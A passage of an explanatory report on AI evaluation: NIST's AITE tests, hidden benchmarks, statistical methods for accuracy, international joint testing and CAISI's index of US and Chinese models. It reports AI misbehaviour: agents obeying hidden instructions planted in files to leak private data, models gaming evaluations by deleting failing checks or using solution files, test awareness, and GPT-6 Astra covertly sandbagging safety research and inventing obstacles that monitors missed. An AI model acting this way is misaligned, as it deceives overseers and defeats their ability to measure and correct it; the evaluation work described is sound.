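|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Genomics | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) | 0.5 |
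| Public safety | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) | 1 |

On quantum dots, the model did worse than a program that always answers "one third each". On genomics, it did worse than a coin toss, and reversing all its answers would have given an error rate of 0.44. It seems to have detected something in the images but linked it to the wrong answer, or misinterpreted the question. On public safety, it did well. If the printed weights are right, it raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of emergencies.

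The test of one older model was meant to show that the evaluation system works, and it doesn't measure how good frontier models are at these tasks. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* scheduled the evaluation period to start in August 2026. NIST (2026) described four phases in a road map, from "a very limited number" of additional tests and models to, eventually, hundreds of tasks and a fully automated system. It gave no dates for the later phases, which depend on capacity and on how many people want to take part.

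### Where hidden questions come from

Published material is the easiest source of expert questions, but models may already have seen it. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* (November 2026) introduced MedChemBench, a test of reasoning about potential medicines. Its 99 questions come from 117 papers and patents. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available points, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%. However, the Chinese news report *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (IT之家, 2026) says OpenAI cautioned that it could not rule out earlier exposure to the published material. Some of the 26-point gain could therefore come from memorization, and people outside OpenAI cannot easily tell how much.

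AITE avoids this by borrowing data that the owners have never released. But many owners will not lend their data even to NIST, and many AI companies will not hand over their models. To help with this, CAISI has made an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing across organisations without pooling their data. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), published in March, the two will research ways to evaluate AI while keeping the data, the model or the benchmark confidential. A hospital, for example, might let a tester measure a model on patient records that never leave the hospital. CAISI hopes to use the methods to study questions such as how much AI raises workers' productivity. The agreement is for research and has not yet produced a test.

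Another way is to pay experts to write new questions. In October 2026, the data and testing company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its agreement with CAISI. The center had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Government specialists helped decide what the questions should cover. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote 600 questions whose answers could help either an honest researcher or someone trying to make something dangerous, and reviewers with doctorates checked the questions.

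In *DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50% accuracy. The best scored about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% alone and about 48% with a model's help. The assisted score is close to the average model's score, so these people may have relied mostly on the models. *DualChem* also found that models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway, and that their ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

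For a government, DualChem is more immediately useful than AITE, because its questions concern a danger that officials had identified themselves. But the first benchmark came 20 months after the agreement was signed in February 2025, and frontier models changed a great deal in that time. Scale also has a commercial interest in the arrangement. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could easily do the same "over and over again" in other fields.

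Scale keeps the DualChem questions private, and the security company Gray Swan does the same with the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. As with ARC Prize's hidden tasks, some questions may still leak to companies that run their models only on their own servers. NIST can avoid this with open models by running them in its own environment. For the strongest closed models, it would need the company's weights, the company's promise not to keep the data, or the kind of software OpenMined is developing.

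Hiding the test data also doesn't prevent a milder kind of overfitting. If a company can submit new versions repeatedly and see each score, it can keep whichever changes happen to suit the test. Replacing some of the test items every year, as NIST did with its speech recordings, would help.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Hidden questions prevent anyone from inflating a score by seeing the test in advance, but they don't show how much the score would change with different questions. A model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly has an accuracy of 86%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter for a university course, observes that almost nobody cares about those particular 500. People report the accuracy because they expect the model to do about as well on similar questions.

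*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), which NIST calls AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. Estimates of the two are often nearly the same, but their uncertainties can be very different.

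Suppose a tester puts each of a benchmark's 100 questions to a model ten times. The model gets 60 questions right every time, 20 wrong every time, and each of the other 20 right on five of the ten attempts. Its accuracy is (60 × 1 + 20 × 0 + 20 × 0.5) / 100 = 70%.

Because the questions are fixed, the only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from the model's inconsistency. The 80 questions with consistent answers add no uncertainty. For each of the other 20, the estimated variance of the average score is 0.5 × 0.5 / 9 ≈ 0.028. The standard error of the overall accuracy is therefore √(20 × 0.028) / 100 ≈ 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from 68.5% to 71.5%.

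For generalized accuracy, the 100 questions are a sample, and another sample could be easier or harder, so the tester needs to know how much scores vary between questions. Sixty questions have a score of 1, twenty have 0 and twenty have 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.40. Dividing by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 0.04, or 4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 62% to 78%, more than five times as wide as the previous interval, which was calculated from the same answers.

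A rival model with 74% and a similar pattern of answers clearly did better on these 100 questions, but it is much less certain that it would also do better on the next 100. Asking every question a thousand times instead of ten would nearly eliminate the narrow interval but barely change the wide one. To shrink the wide interval, the tester needs more questions or a statistical model that uses the existing answers more efficiently.

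NIST proposes a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other sciences that AI testers seldom use. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a study of the environmental costs of AI research, used one to compare language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers. The version in *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) has separate terms for questions and papers. With just one term for the difficulty of each test question, a model of this type is:

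logit(*p*ᵢⱼ) = α + βᵢ + *u*ⱼ, where *u*ⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that AI model *i* answers question *j* correctly. The logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale, so that the terms can be added. The baseline α is common to all models, βᵢ is the ability of model *i*, and *u*ⱼ is how easy question *j* is. The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed quantities and the question effects as random draws from a normal distribution with variance σ².

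Suppose that α + βᵢ is 1. On a typical question, where *u*ⱼ is 0, the AI model has a 73% chance of being right. On a hard question with *u*ⱼ = −2, its chance falls to 27%. To estimate generalized accuracy, the tester averages these chances over the whole distribution of difficulty, including levels that no question in the benchmark happened to have. Because all the AI models answer the same questions, each one's answers help to establish how hard the questions are. (Item response theory, which the US government's index of American and Chinese models uses, is closely related.)

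Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the mixed model gave similar accuracies to a plain average but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. Testers who use it without saying which accuracy they mean may overstate the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, while their readers may assume the score measures something broader than performance on the benchmark.

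The analysis also found patterns that a single score doesn't show. Chemistry was the hardest subject on GPQA-Diamond, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. On another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on spotting invalid logical arguments. Compared with the logic questions, the models answered a given table question more consistently each time they were asked, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. An office that used such a model for tables could try to learn which questions not to give it. For logic, asking the same question several times and comparing the answers would be more likely to help.

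Other researchers have begun to use similar models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, gives each prompt its own random term because the same prompt recurs under several test conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examined benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that the data from several of these benchmarks were consistent with no real difference between the models. A mixed model that yields only a best estimate does not show this uncertainty, so the paper recommends Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values, when data are sparse. It also warns that adding up ability and difficulty may be too crude. If one model is better at chemistry and another at physics, no single ability figure describes either of them well.

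Generalized accuracy also assumes that the questions are something like a random sample from a larger set. Pallett had run into this problem in 1988. Earlier descriptions of the speech tests had called the choice of sentences random, but the sentences were typically the first 25 on each speaker's tape. People tended to read carefully at the start of a session and more casually towards the end. The October 1987 tests had also reused sentences that BBN's system had got wrong in March, which made the average score look worse. A formula could have corrected these problems only if somebody had known about them.

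AITE has a similar problem. NIST calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which usually means resampling the existing test items many times and measuring how much the score varies. The genomics images come mainly from difficult regions of the genome, because most of a genome contains no variants. The narrow interval from 10,000 images therefore applies to difficult regions, and a model could do much better or worse on ordinary ones.

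### Testing for a particular use

Princeton University researchers raised a different objection when NIST asked for comments on AI 800-2, its draft guideline on running benchmarks. They reported preliminary evidence from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models that accuracy alone is not enough. They used twelve measures of reliability borrowed from safety-critical engineering, and cited a growing number of reports of agents that do well on benchmarks but worse in real use.

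NIST addresses this problem by letting organisations design tests around their needs. In August 2026 it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a draft and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework's four stages take an organisation from its goals to a custom assessment made up of "events" and "tools" that produce data on what it wants to know. A hospital considering an AI note-taker might, for instance, combine an accuracy test with a trial on one ward. NIST's ARIA programme is based on the same idea. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, it supplements model testing with deliberate attempts at misuse and trials involving human users.

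Custom tests should predict success in a particular workplace better than a shared benchmark, but they are of little use for tracking AI progress because nobody can compare results from tests that different organisations designed for themselves.

### Can narrow tests track general-purpose models?

The common-task method suited speech recognition because the test task was close to what users wanted, a correct transcript. A general-purpose model has no such single task. AITE has 10,000 genomics images but only three tasks, and the number of tasks is the sample size for a claim about AI models in general. NIST warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, and says only that "some generalization" may become possible with many more tasks.

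Even hundreds of tasks would not be a random sample of the work AI might do. NIST will choose early datasets for their likely impact and for how easily they fit into the system. Still, AITE could become a useful check on companies' claims. Developers have little reason to train a model specially to read quantum dot diagrams, so if scores rose together on a hundred such obscure tasks, it would be good evidence that models were improving broadly.

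To show a trend, NIST would have to keep its old tests running for a while after it introduces harder ones. The speech series is hard to interpret partly because each change of task started a new curve. If NIST runs the same models on both the old and the new test, analysts can connect the two sets of scores.

Elicitation is a more serious weakness. Two of the three tasks use one fixed prompt for every model, which has the same drawback as ARC Prize's standard harness. Example Model 1 might have scored poorly on quantum dots because it could not read the diagrams, or because it failed to express its answer as sensible probabilities. A laboratory that wanted to use the model would try several prompts, give it examples and perhaps let it run image-analysis software. AITE scores probably show what a model does with little help, so they are best read as low estimates of its capability.

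Voluntary entry creates another kind of gap. DARPA funded the systems in the early speech tests, so their developers had a strong reason to take part. AI companies do not depend on NIST for money. Since NIST publishes every result with the entrant's name, a company that expects to do badly can protect its reputation by staying away. It can also enter only its best model, or wait until a model is on sale. Companies have even less reason to submit unreleased models, from which officials would learn the most about what is coming.

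Changes in which models enter can then distort the trend. If only open models enter in 2026 and the leading closed models join in 2027, the best score will jump even if no model has improved. Testing every major model on release would avoid this. NIST could test open models without asking anyone, but for closed models it would need the developers' cooperation, or at least paid access on terms that keep the test data out of training sets.

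## What ten governments have agreed about testing language models

AI companies sell the same models in many countries. If one government's testers cannot reproduce another's results, they have to repeat the work or trust the results. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco to develop common methods. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members' institutes as technical organisations, and the members' agreements since then have covered methods, not laws.

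Members arranged to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026, but India does not belong to the Network. China is not a member either, although its companies make many of the strongest open models. When the Network tested models in Mandarin, Australia ran the extra checks.

The United States was the group's first chair. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) listed four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator.

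The UK and the US describe the Network's purpose differently. In the press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". American officials wrote in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that they take part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", which makes Chinese membership unlikely. Dropping "safety" from the name probably made cooperation easier, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error.

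### Three joint tests

Before they wrote any guidance, the members tested models together.

| Published | Led by | Models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, academic knowledge in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, cyberattack skills |
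| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, cyberattack skills |

In the first exercise, three teams tested the same Llama model on the same school mathematics problems and got different scores, although all three gave it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American team measured an accuracy of 96.4% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code and the model's answers to find out why. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their software extracted the final answers differently. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. Nobody would have noticed the problem if only one government had run the test.

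The second exercise tested safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with crime or revealing private information. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Another model graded the responses, and native speakers checked its grades. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that safeguards in the other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10–15%.

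The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages until the native speakers found errors, especially in Telugu and Farsi. Some annotators also changed their minds when they reread a response. Refusals can be hard to recognise because in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi the models tended to avoid a blunt "no", which would be impolite.

The UK led the cyber part of this exercise. The members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which made the review faster than in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

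### What happened when the Network tested agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest exercise, in which Singapore gave two agents, Models A and B, 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests with a trap, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. An agent passed if it refused the criminal request, ignored the hidden instruction or avoided the trap.

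Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, with rates from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B passed 23%, with rates from 14% to 35%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best pass rates reached about 99%. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but the drop is large enough to suggest that safeguards built for chat work less well when a model can take actions.

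The pass rate measures both safety and competence. An agent that failed to complete a harmless request failed the task even if it did nothing dangerous, and in English this happened on about 30% of harmless tasks. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's testers found that both models had higher pass rates in Farsi than in English when the user's request was harmless. They suspected the models were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The French testers concluded that a single pass rate for all three kinds of task was extremely hard to interpret.

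Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and their verdicts differed from those of human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases. For most languages, the model graders were more lenient than the humans. Both classified one task, moving money from stolen accounts into a personal account, as harmless. An error rate of this size also matters outside this exercise, because companies and governments increasingly use models to grade other models, as human graders are slow and expensive.

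The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber tests on two open models, E and F. The United States did not take part, though the testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark, Cybench, which has 40 professional-level hacking exercises. The other benchmark, InterCode, has 79 easier ones. In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F in 56.5% and 8.2%. The testers also varied the prompts, the tools and the randomness of the models' output, but none of these affected the score nearly as much as the choice of benchmark.

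Model E used up its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. Doubling the limit hardly raised its score, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain most of these failures. Model E often repeated the same plan without making progress, while Model F tended to stop early.

Some failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of trouble in the test environment, such as missing files or broken connections, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on InterCode and 13% of Model E's. One task told the agent to read "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which spoiled four out of ten attempts. In the write-up's detailed analysis, more random output lowered Model E's score and barely affected Model F's, but the closing summary mistakenly reverses the two models. UK AISI's *International joint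 testing exercise*, a shorter account, repeats the error. The error would mislead anyone who relied on the summary to decide how to set up either model.

### The consensus of February 2026

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which the UK's AI Security Institute set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They also agreed that evaluators should choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its likely performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly. Evaluators should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and consider different languages and cultures. They should report each test separately, explain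 the main findings in language that policymakers understand, and include estimates of uncertainty.

Few scientists would object to any of this, but the joint tests show why it was worth writing down. By reading transcripts together, the three teams in the pilot discovered that their mathematics scores differed for no good reason. The open questions are harder because each involves a conflict of interests or a policy choice.

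One question is whether evaluators should start from a risk model, a theory of how the ability they are measuring could lead to harm. A risk model for cyberattacks might specify who the attacker is, what the attacker already knows and which step the AI makes easier. Using a risk model makes a test more relevant, but governments would have to agree on which harms are plausible. Evaluators don't need one to find out which language model translates best.

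Evaluators also have to decide what to test when money, time and staff are short. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal by France's evaluation institute, INESIA, to start from the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. Evaluators would run light tests first and go deeper only if those show something. This is sensible, but it won't produce a common list of priorities, because Kenya and the United States have different decisions to make.

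Governments deciding how much to publish about their tests must weigh reproducibility against security. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), argued for openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous material such as questions about weapons, methods for breaking safeguards, and a large share of the test questions, which would be withheld to prevent contamination. Outsiders would therefore find it hardest to check the tests that matter most for national security, though trusted governments could see more than the public, and developers could see the weaknesses they need to fix.

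Standard report templates would make results easier to compare, but evaluations vary so much that the members could not agree on how strict a template should be. ISED warned that a rigid format could encourage gaming. A company that knows exactly what it must report can prepare for those items and neglect the rest.

The last open question is how to test an AI system as opposed to a model. A hospital's chatbot, for example, consists of a model plus instructions, filters, software and the hospital's own documents, and changing any of these can change the result. Singapore's institute recommended building realistic test environments and examining how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself. But making a test more like one hospital makes its results less applicable to others.

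### The guidance of July 2026, step by step

The Network published its first full guidance, *Best Practice*, at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the buyer, and it assumes they will use existing benchmarks. It covers automated tests, in which software or another model grades the answers. Much of it comes from NIST's draft guideline, AI 800-2, and it often refers evaluators to that draft for details.

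Suppose a health ministry wants to know which model would be most useful to hospital pharmacists. The evaluator first writes down this objective, because a test for choosing a product needs different settings from one for detecting a danger.

The evaluator then defines the construct, the specific ability to measure. "Answering questions about harmful interactions between prescription drugs" is a better definition than "medical knowledge", which is too vague. The evaluator should also state what the definition excludes, such as calculating doses. If the ability has several parts, such as remembering facts and reading a patient's record, the evaluator should measure them separately. Otherwise a low score caused by misreading records could be mistaken for a lack of drug knowledge.

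The evaluator then selects a benchmark by surveying the public ones, reading some of the questions and checking whether they match the construct. A saturated benchmark can't help the ministry choose between models, and one that has been online for years may be contaminated. Knowing how pharmacists score also helps, since a model's score of 80% could be excellent or alarming.

The Network also warns that automatic grading may lead evaluators to favour questions that a machine can score easily, such as multiple-choice ones, even when a user such as a pharmacist needs a clear explanation. The guidance therefore recommends comparing the automatic grades with human ones on a sample of answers, a check that exposed the lenient graders in the agent exercise.

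The protocol sets out which questions to include, how to word the prompts, which settings to use and how to score the answers. The Network adopts three principles from NIST's draft: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and the cost should be reasonable. These principles often conflict. For example, a realistic test with long patient records and several attempts at each question may cost many times more than a short quiz.

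The Network adds the most on elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimization". Evaluators may improve their prompts and settings by trial and error, but not on the questions they use for the final score. If they try twenty prompts on the same questions and report the best result, part of that result is luck. The Network therefore suggests dividing a benchmark into three sets: two to five questions to get to know the model, 70–80% of the questions to tune the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score.

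This is good practice, but it leaves few questions for the final score when a benchmark is small. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the final score would depend on eight to twelve of them, and a single task could move it by 8 percentage points or more. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning. With small ones, the evaluator has to choose between a score inflated by tuning and a very uncertain one. Tuning on a similar benchmark, if one exists, would avoid this.

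Before the full run, evaluators should do small trial runs and record the model's version, the provider and every setting. They then look for faults such as cheating. Some models search for the answers online, delete a check that their program fails, or use a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and read transcripts or have another model scan them.

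A provider may also run a model in a weakened form, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save money. To detect this, the Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. But an evaluator who looks for faults only when a score is lower than the developer's will correct errors that lower the score and leave those that raise it. Over many tests, independent results would move closer to the developer's own.

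### Identical conditions or best performance?

The Network tells evaluators to grade all answers by the same rules but lets them vary how they obtain the answers. Depending on the purpose of the test, they should give every model the same prompt or give each model the prompt that suits it best. The two approaches can rank the same models differently.

In the 2024 pilot, the teams tested Llama on SQuAD2.0, a set of reading questions, some of which have no answer in the text. They scored the answers using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave). If the correct answer is "San Francisco Bay" and the model writes "San Francisco", precision is 1, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. The British team used basic instructions and got an average of 73.3%. The Singaporean team added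 four examples and got 77.5%. The American team asked the model to reason step by step, spent more time improving the instructions, and got 82.7%.

Now imagine a rival model with the scores in the last column.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 405B (measured) | Rival (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| British, basic | 73.3% | 78% |
| American, detailed | 82.7% | 80% |
| Tuned for the rival | – | 85% |

The rival leads by 4.7 points with the British prompt, but Llama leads by 2.7 points with the American one. If each model gets the best prompt found for it, the rival leads by 2.3 points. Testing models under identical conditions can therefore still be unfair, because the chosen conditions may favour one model.

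Changing the prompt also distorts trends, as the change of harness did on ARC-AGI-3. A government that used the British prompt one year and the American prompt the next would record a gain of 9.4 points for a model that had not changed. Keeping the old prompt would prevent this, but it would underrate any new model that needs different instructions. The best solution is probably to report two series, one with a fixed setup and one with the best setup testers can find in a fixed number of hours. The first would show how much the models have improved under constant conditions, and the second would be closer to what a determined user could get from them. Testing everything twice is expensive, which is perhaps why the Network leaves the choice to the evaluator.

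### Models that hold back

Evaluators who use elicitation assume that a model performs badly because of a poor prompt, too little computing power or the wrong tools. A model might also behave differently because it notices the test. In the 2025 agent exercise, the testers counted at least seven cases in English in which a model seemed to realise that its environment was simulated. One agent invented an identity for a US Social Security application, then added that it was crucial to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The Network asks evaluators to report such remarks, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Its guidance does not cover models that deliberately underperform.

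In November 2026, OpenAI described a case of this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as research into making AI more capable, but only about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was doing less. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

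A tester who had used only the safety framing would have underestimated Astra's ability on these tasks by more than a third. A better prompt might not have helped, and neither would reading transcripts in the usual way, since OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. A model with doubts about safety research could plausibly also have doubts about a test of whether it can design a weapon, though the finding does not establish that models hold back on tests of dangerous abilities.

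Government testers could copy OpenAI's method by giving a model the same tasks under two or more descriptions and looking for a gap in performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10% at the usual significance level, they would need roughly 490 independent items under each description, though matching the tasks reduces the number. The method would also miss a model that held back equally under every description.

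### Agents, interpretation and reliability

The guidance excludes attempts to break safeguards, measures of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much AI helps people do a task. It also excludes agent tests, although the Network's largest exercise was about agents and NIST's draft covers them. After the Seoul meeting, the members planned to work on agents next. Companies were by then selling agents widely, so the first agreed guidance covers a kind of test that had become less important.

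The Network's guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results. It follows NIST's draft on choosing and running benchmarks, but not on analysing and reporting results. It does recommend reporting uncertainty, for which Keller and colleagues had supplied a method, and notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Interpreting tests was among the Network's priorities in 2024, but it is closer to policy than choosing a prompt is, and the members may have found it easier to leave out.

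Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone does not show how reliable an agent is, an objection that applies to both documents. If two agents each complete 70 tasks out of 100, they are equally accurate, but one that always fails the same 30 is much more useful than one that fails a different 30 each time. The first agent's owner can learn which jobs not to give it, while the second's has to check everything. The Princeton researchers divide reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as rewording a request, the ability to predict one's own failures, and the severity of the failures. They found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally.

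They wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and reliability a standard objective alongside capability. The Network recommends several attempts at each question, but mainly to reduce uncertainty in the average. This treats inconsistency as noise, although for many users it is one of the most important facts about a model.

How much the Princeton objection matters depends on what the test results are used to decide. In the Network's cyber tests, Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. A company that wants an agent to repair its systems unsupervised should count those 45 as failures. An agency that wants to know what criminals could do should count them as successes, because a criminal can keep trying until an attack works. Testing a model's best performance is therefore right for assessing misuse, and the objection matters less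 there. But the ten governments' agreement leaves a serious gap for hospitals, banks and public offices that want to use AI.

### A possible political vehicle

The Network's and NIST's guidance is voluntary. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" with more political weight in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek it.

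The Network's guidance is an obvious starting point for a method of independent checking, especially since Britain coordinated the work on it. Leaders could commit their governments to accept tests that follow it, or require companies to allow such tests. But the proposal is only a few days old, and governments that agree on how to run a benchmark may still refuse to let foreigners examine their companies' models. The G20 would at least bring in China and India, but it would leave out Singapore, which led or helped lead all three joint tests, unless Britain invites it as a guest.

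## The US index comparing American and Chinese models

From September 2025 to the summer of 2026, CAISI published a series of reports on Chinese AI models. In May 2026 it put American and Chinese models on a single scale and found that the best Chinese one was about eight months behind. The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish such evaluations. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must also assess the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and security flaws or foreign influence in rivals' systems.

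The Chinese models in the series are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. CAISI ran the DeepSeek and Z.ai models on its own cloud servers, so its evaluations, unlike NIST's blind tests, did not depend on developers choosing to enter.

### How many test results become one score

Averaging a model's benchmark scores is misleading when models have taken different tests. A model from 2024 may have high marks on tests that every current model would pass, while a new model has middling marks on much harder ones. CAISI therefore uses item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. AI models are the students and benchmark tasks are the exam questions. CAISI (2026) chose the simplest version, the one-parameter model:

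ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = θᵢ − δⱼ

As in NIST's mixed model, *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that model *i* solves task *j*, and the left side is its logit, the logarithm of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The model's ability is θᵢ and the task's difficulty is δⱼ. If ability equals difficulty, the odds are 1 to 1, so the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

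CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving any given task. Suppose a model solves a task half the time. A model 200 points higher has odds of 3 to 1 and solves it 75% of the time. After a gain of 400 points the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. (CAISI's July reports describe 400 points as a tenfold increase, which is presumably the same scale with different rounding. Chess ratings use the same convention, and CAISI calls its scores "IRT-Estimated Elo".)

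The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model X scores 50% and model Y 90% on an old test, while Y scores 50% and model Z 90% on a new test that X never took. If all the tasks within each test are equally hard, Y is about 400 points above X, and Z is about 400 points above Y. X would then solve about 10% of the new tasks.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any of the predictions, so a model with 800 points is not twice as capable as one with 400.

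In the one-parameter model, an AI model's estimated ability also doesn't depend on which tasks it solved. If two AI models take the same equally weighted tasks and solve the same number, they get the same ability estimate, even if one solved the mathematics tasks and the other the hacking tasks. *Models*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's course, calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores.

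### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and compared it with two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
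| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
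| All | CAISI's score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

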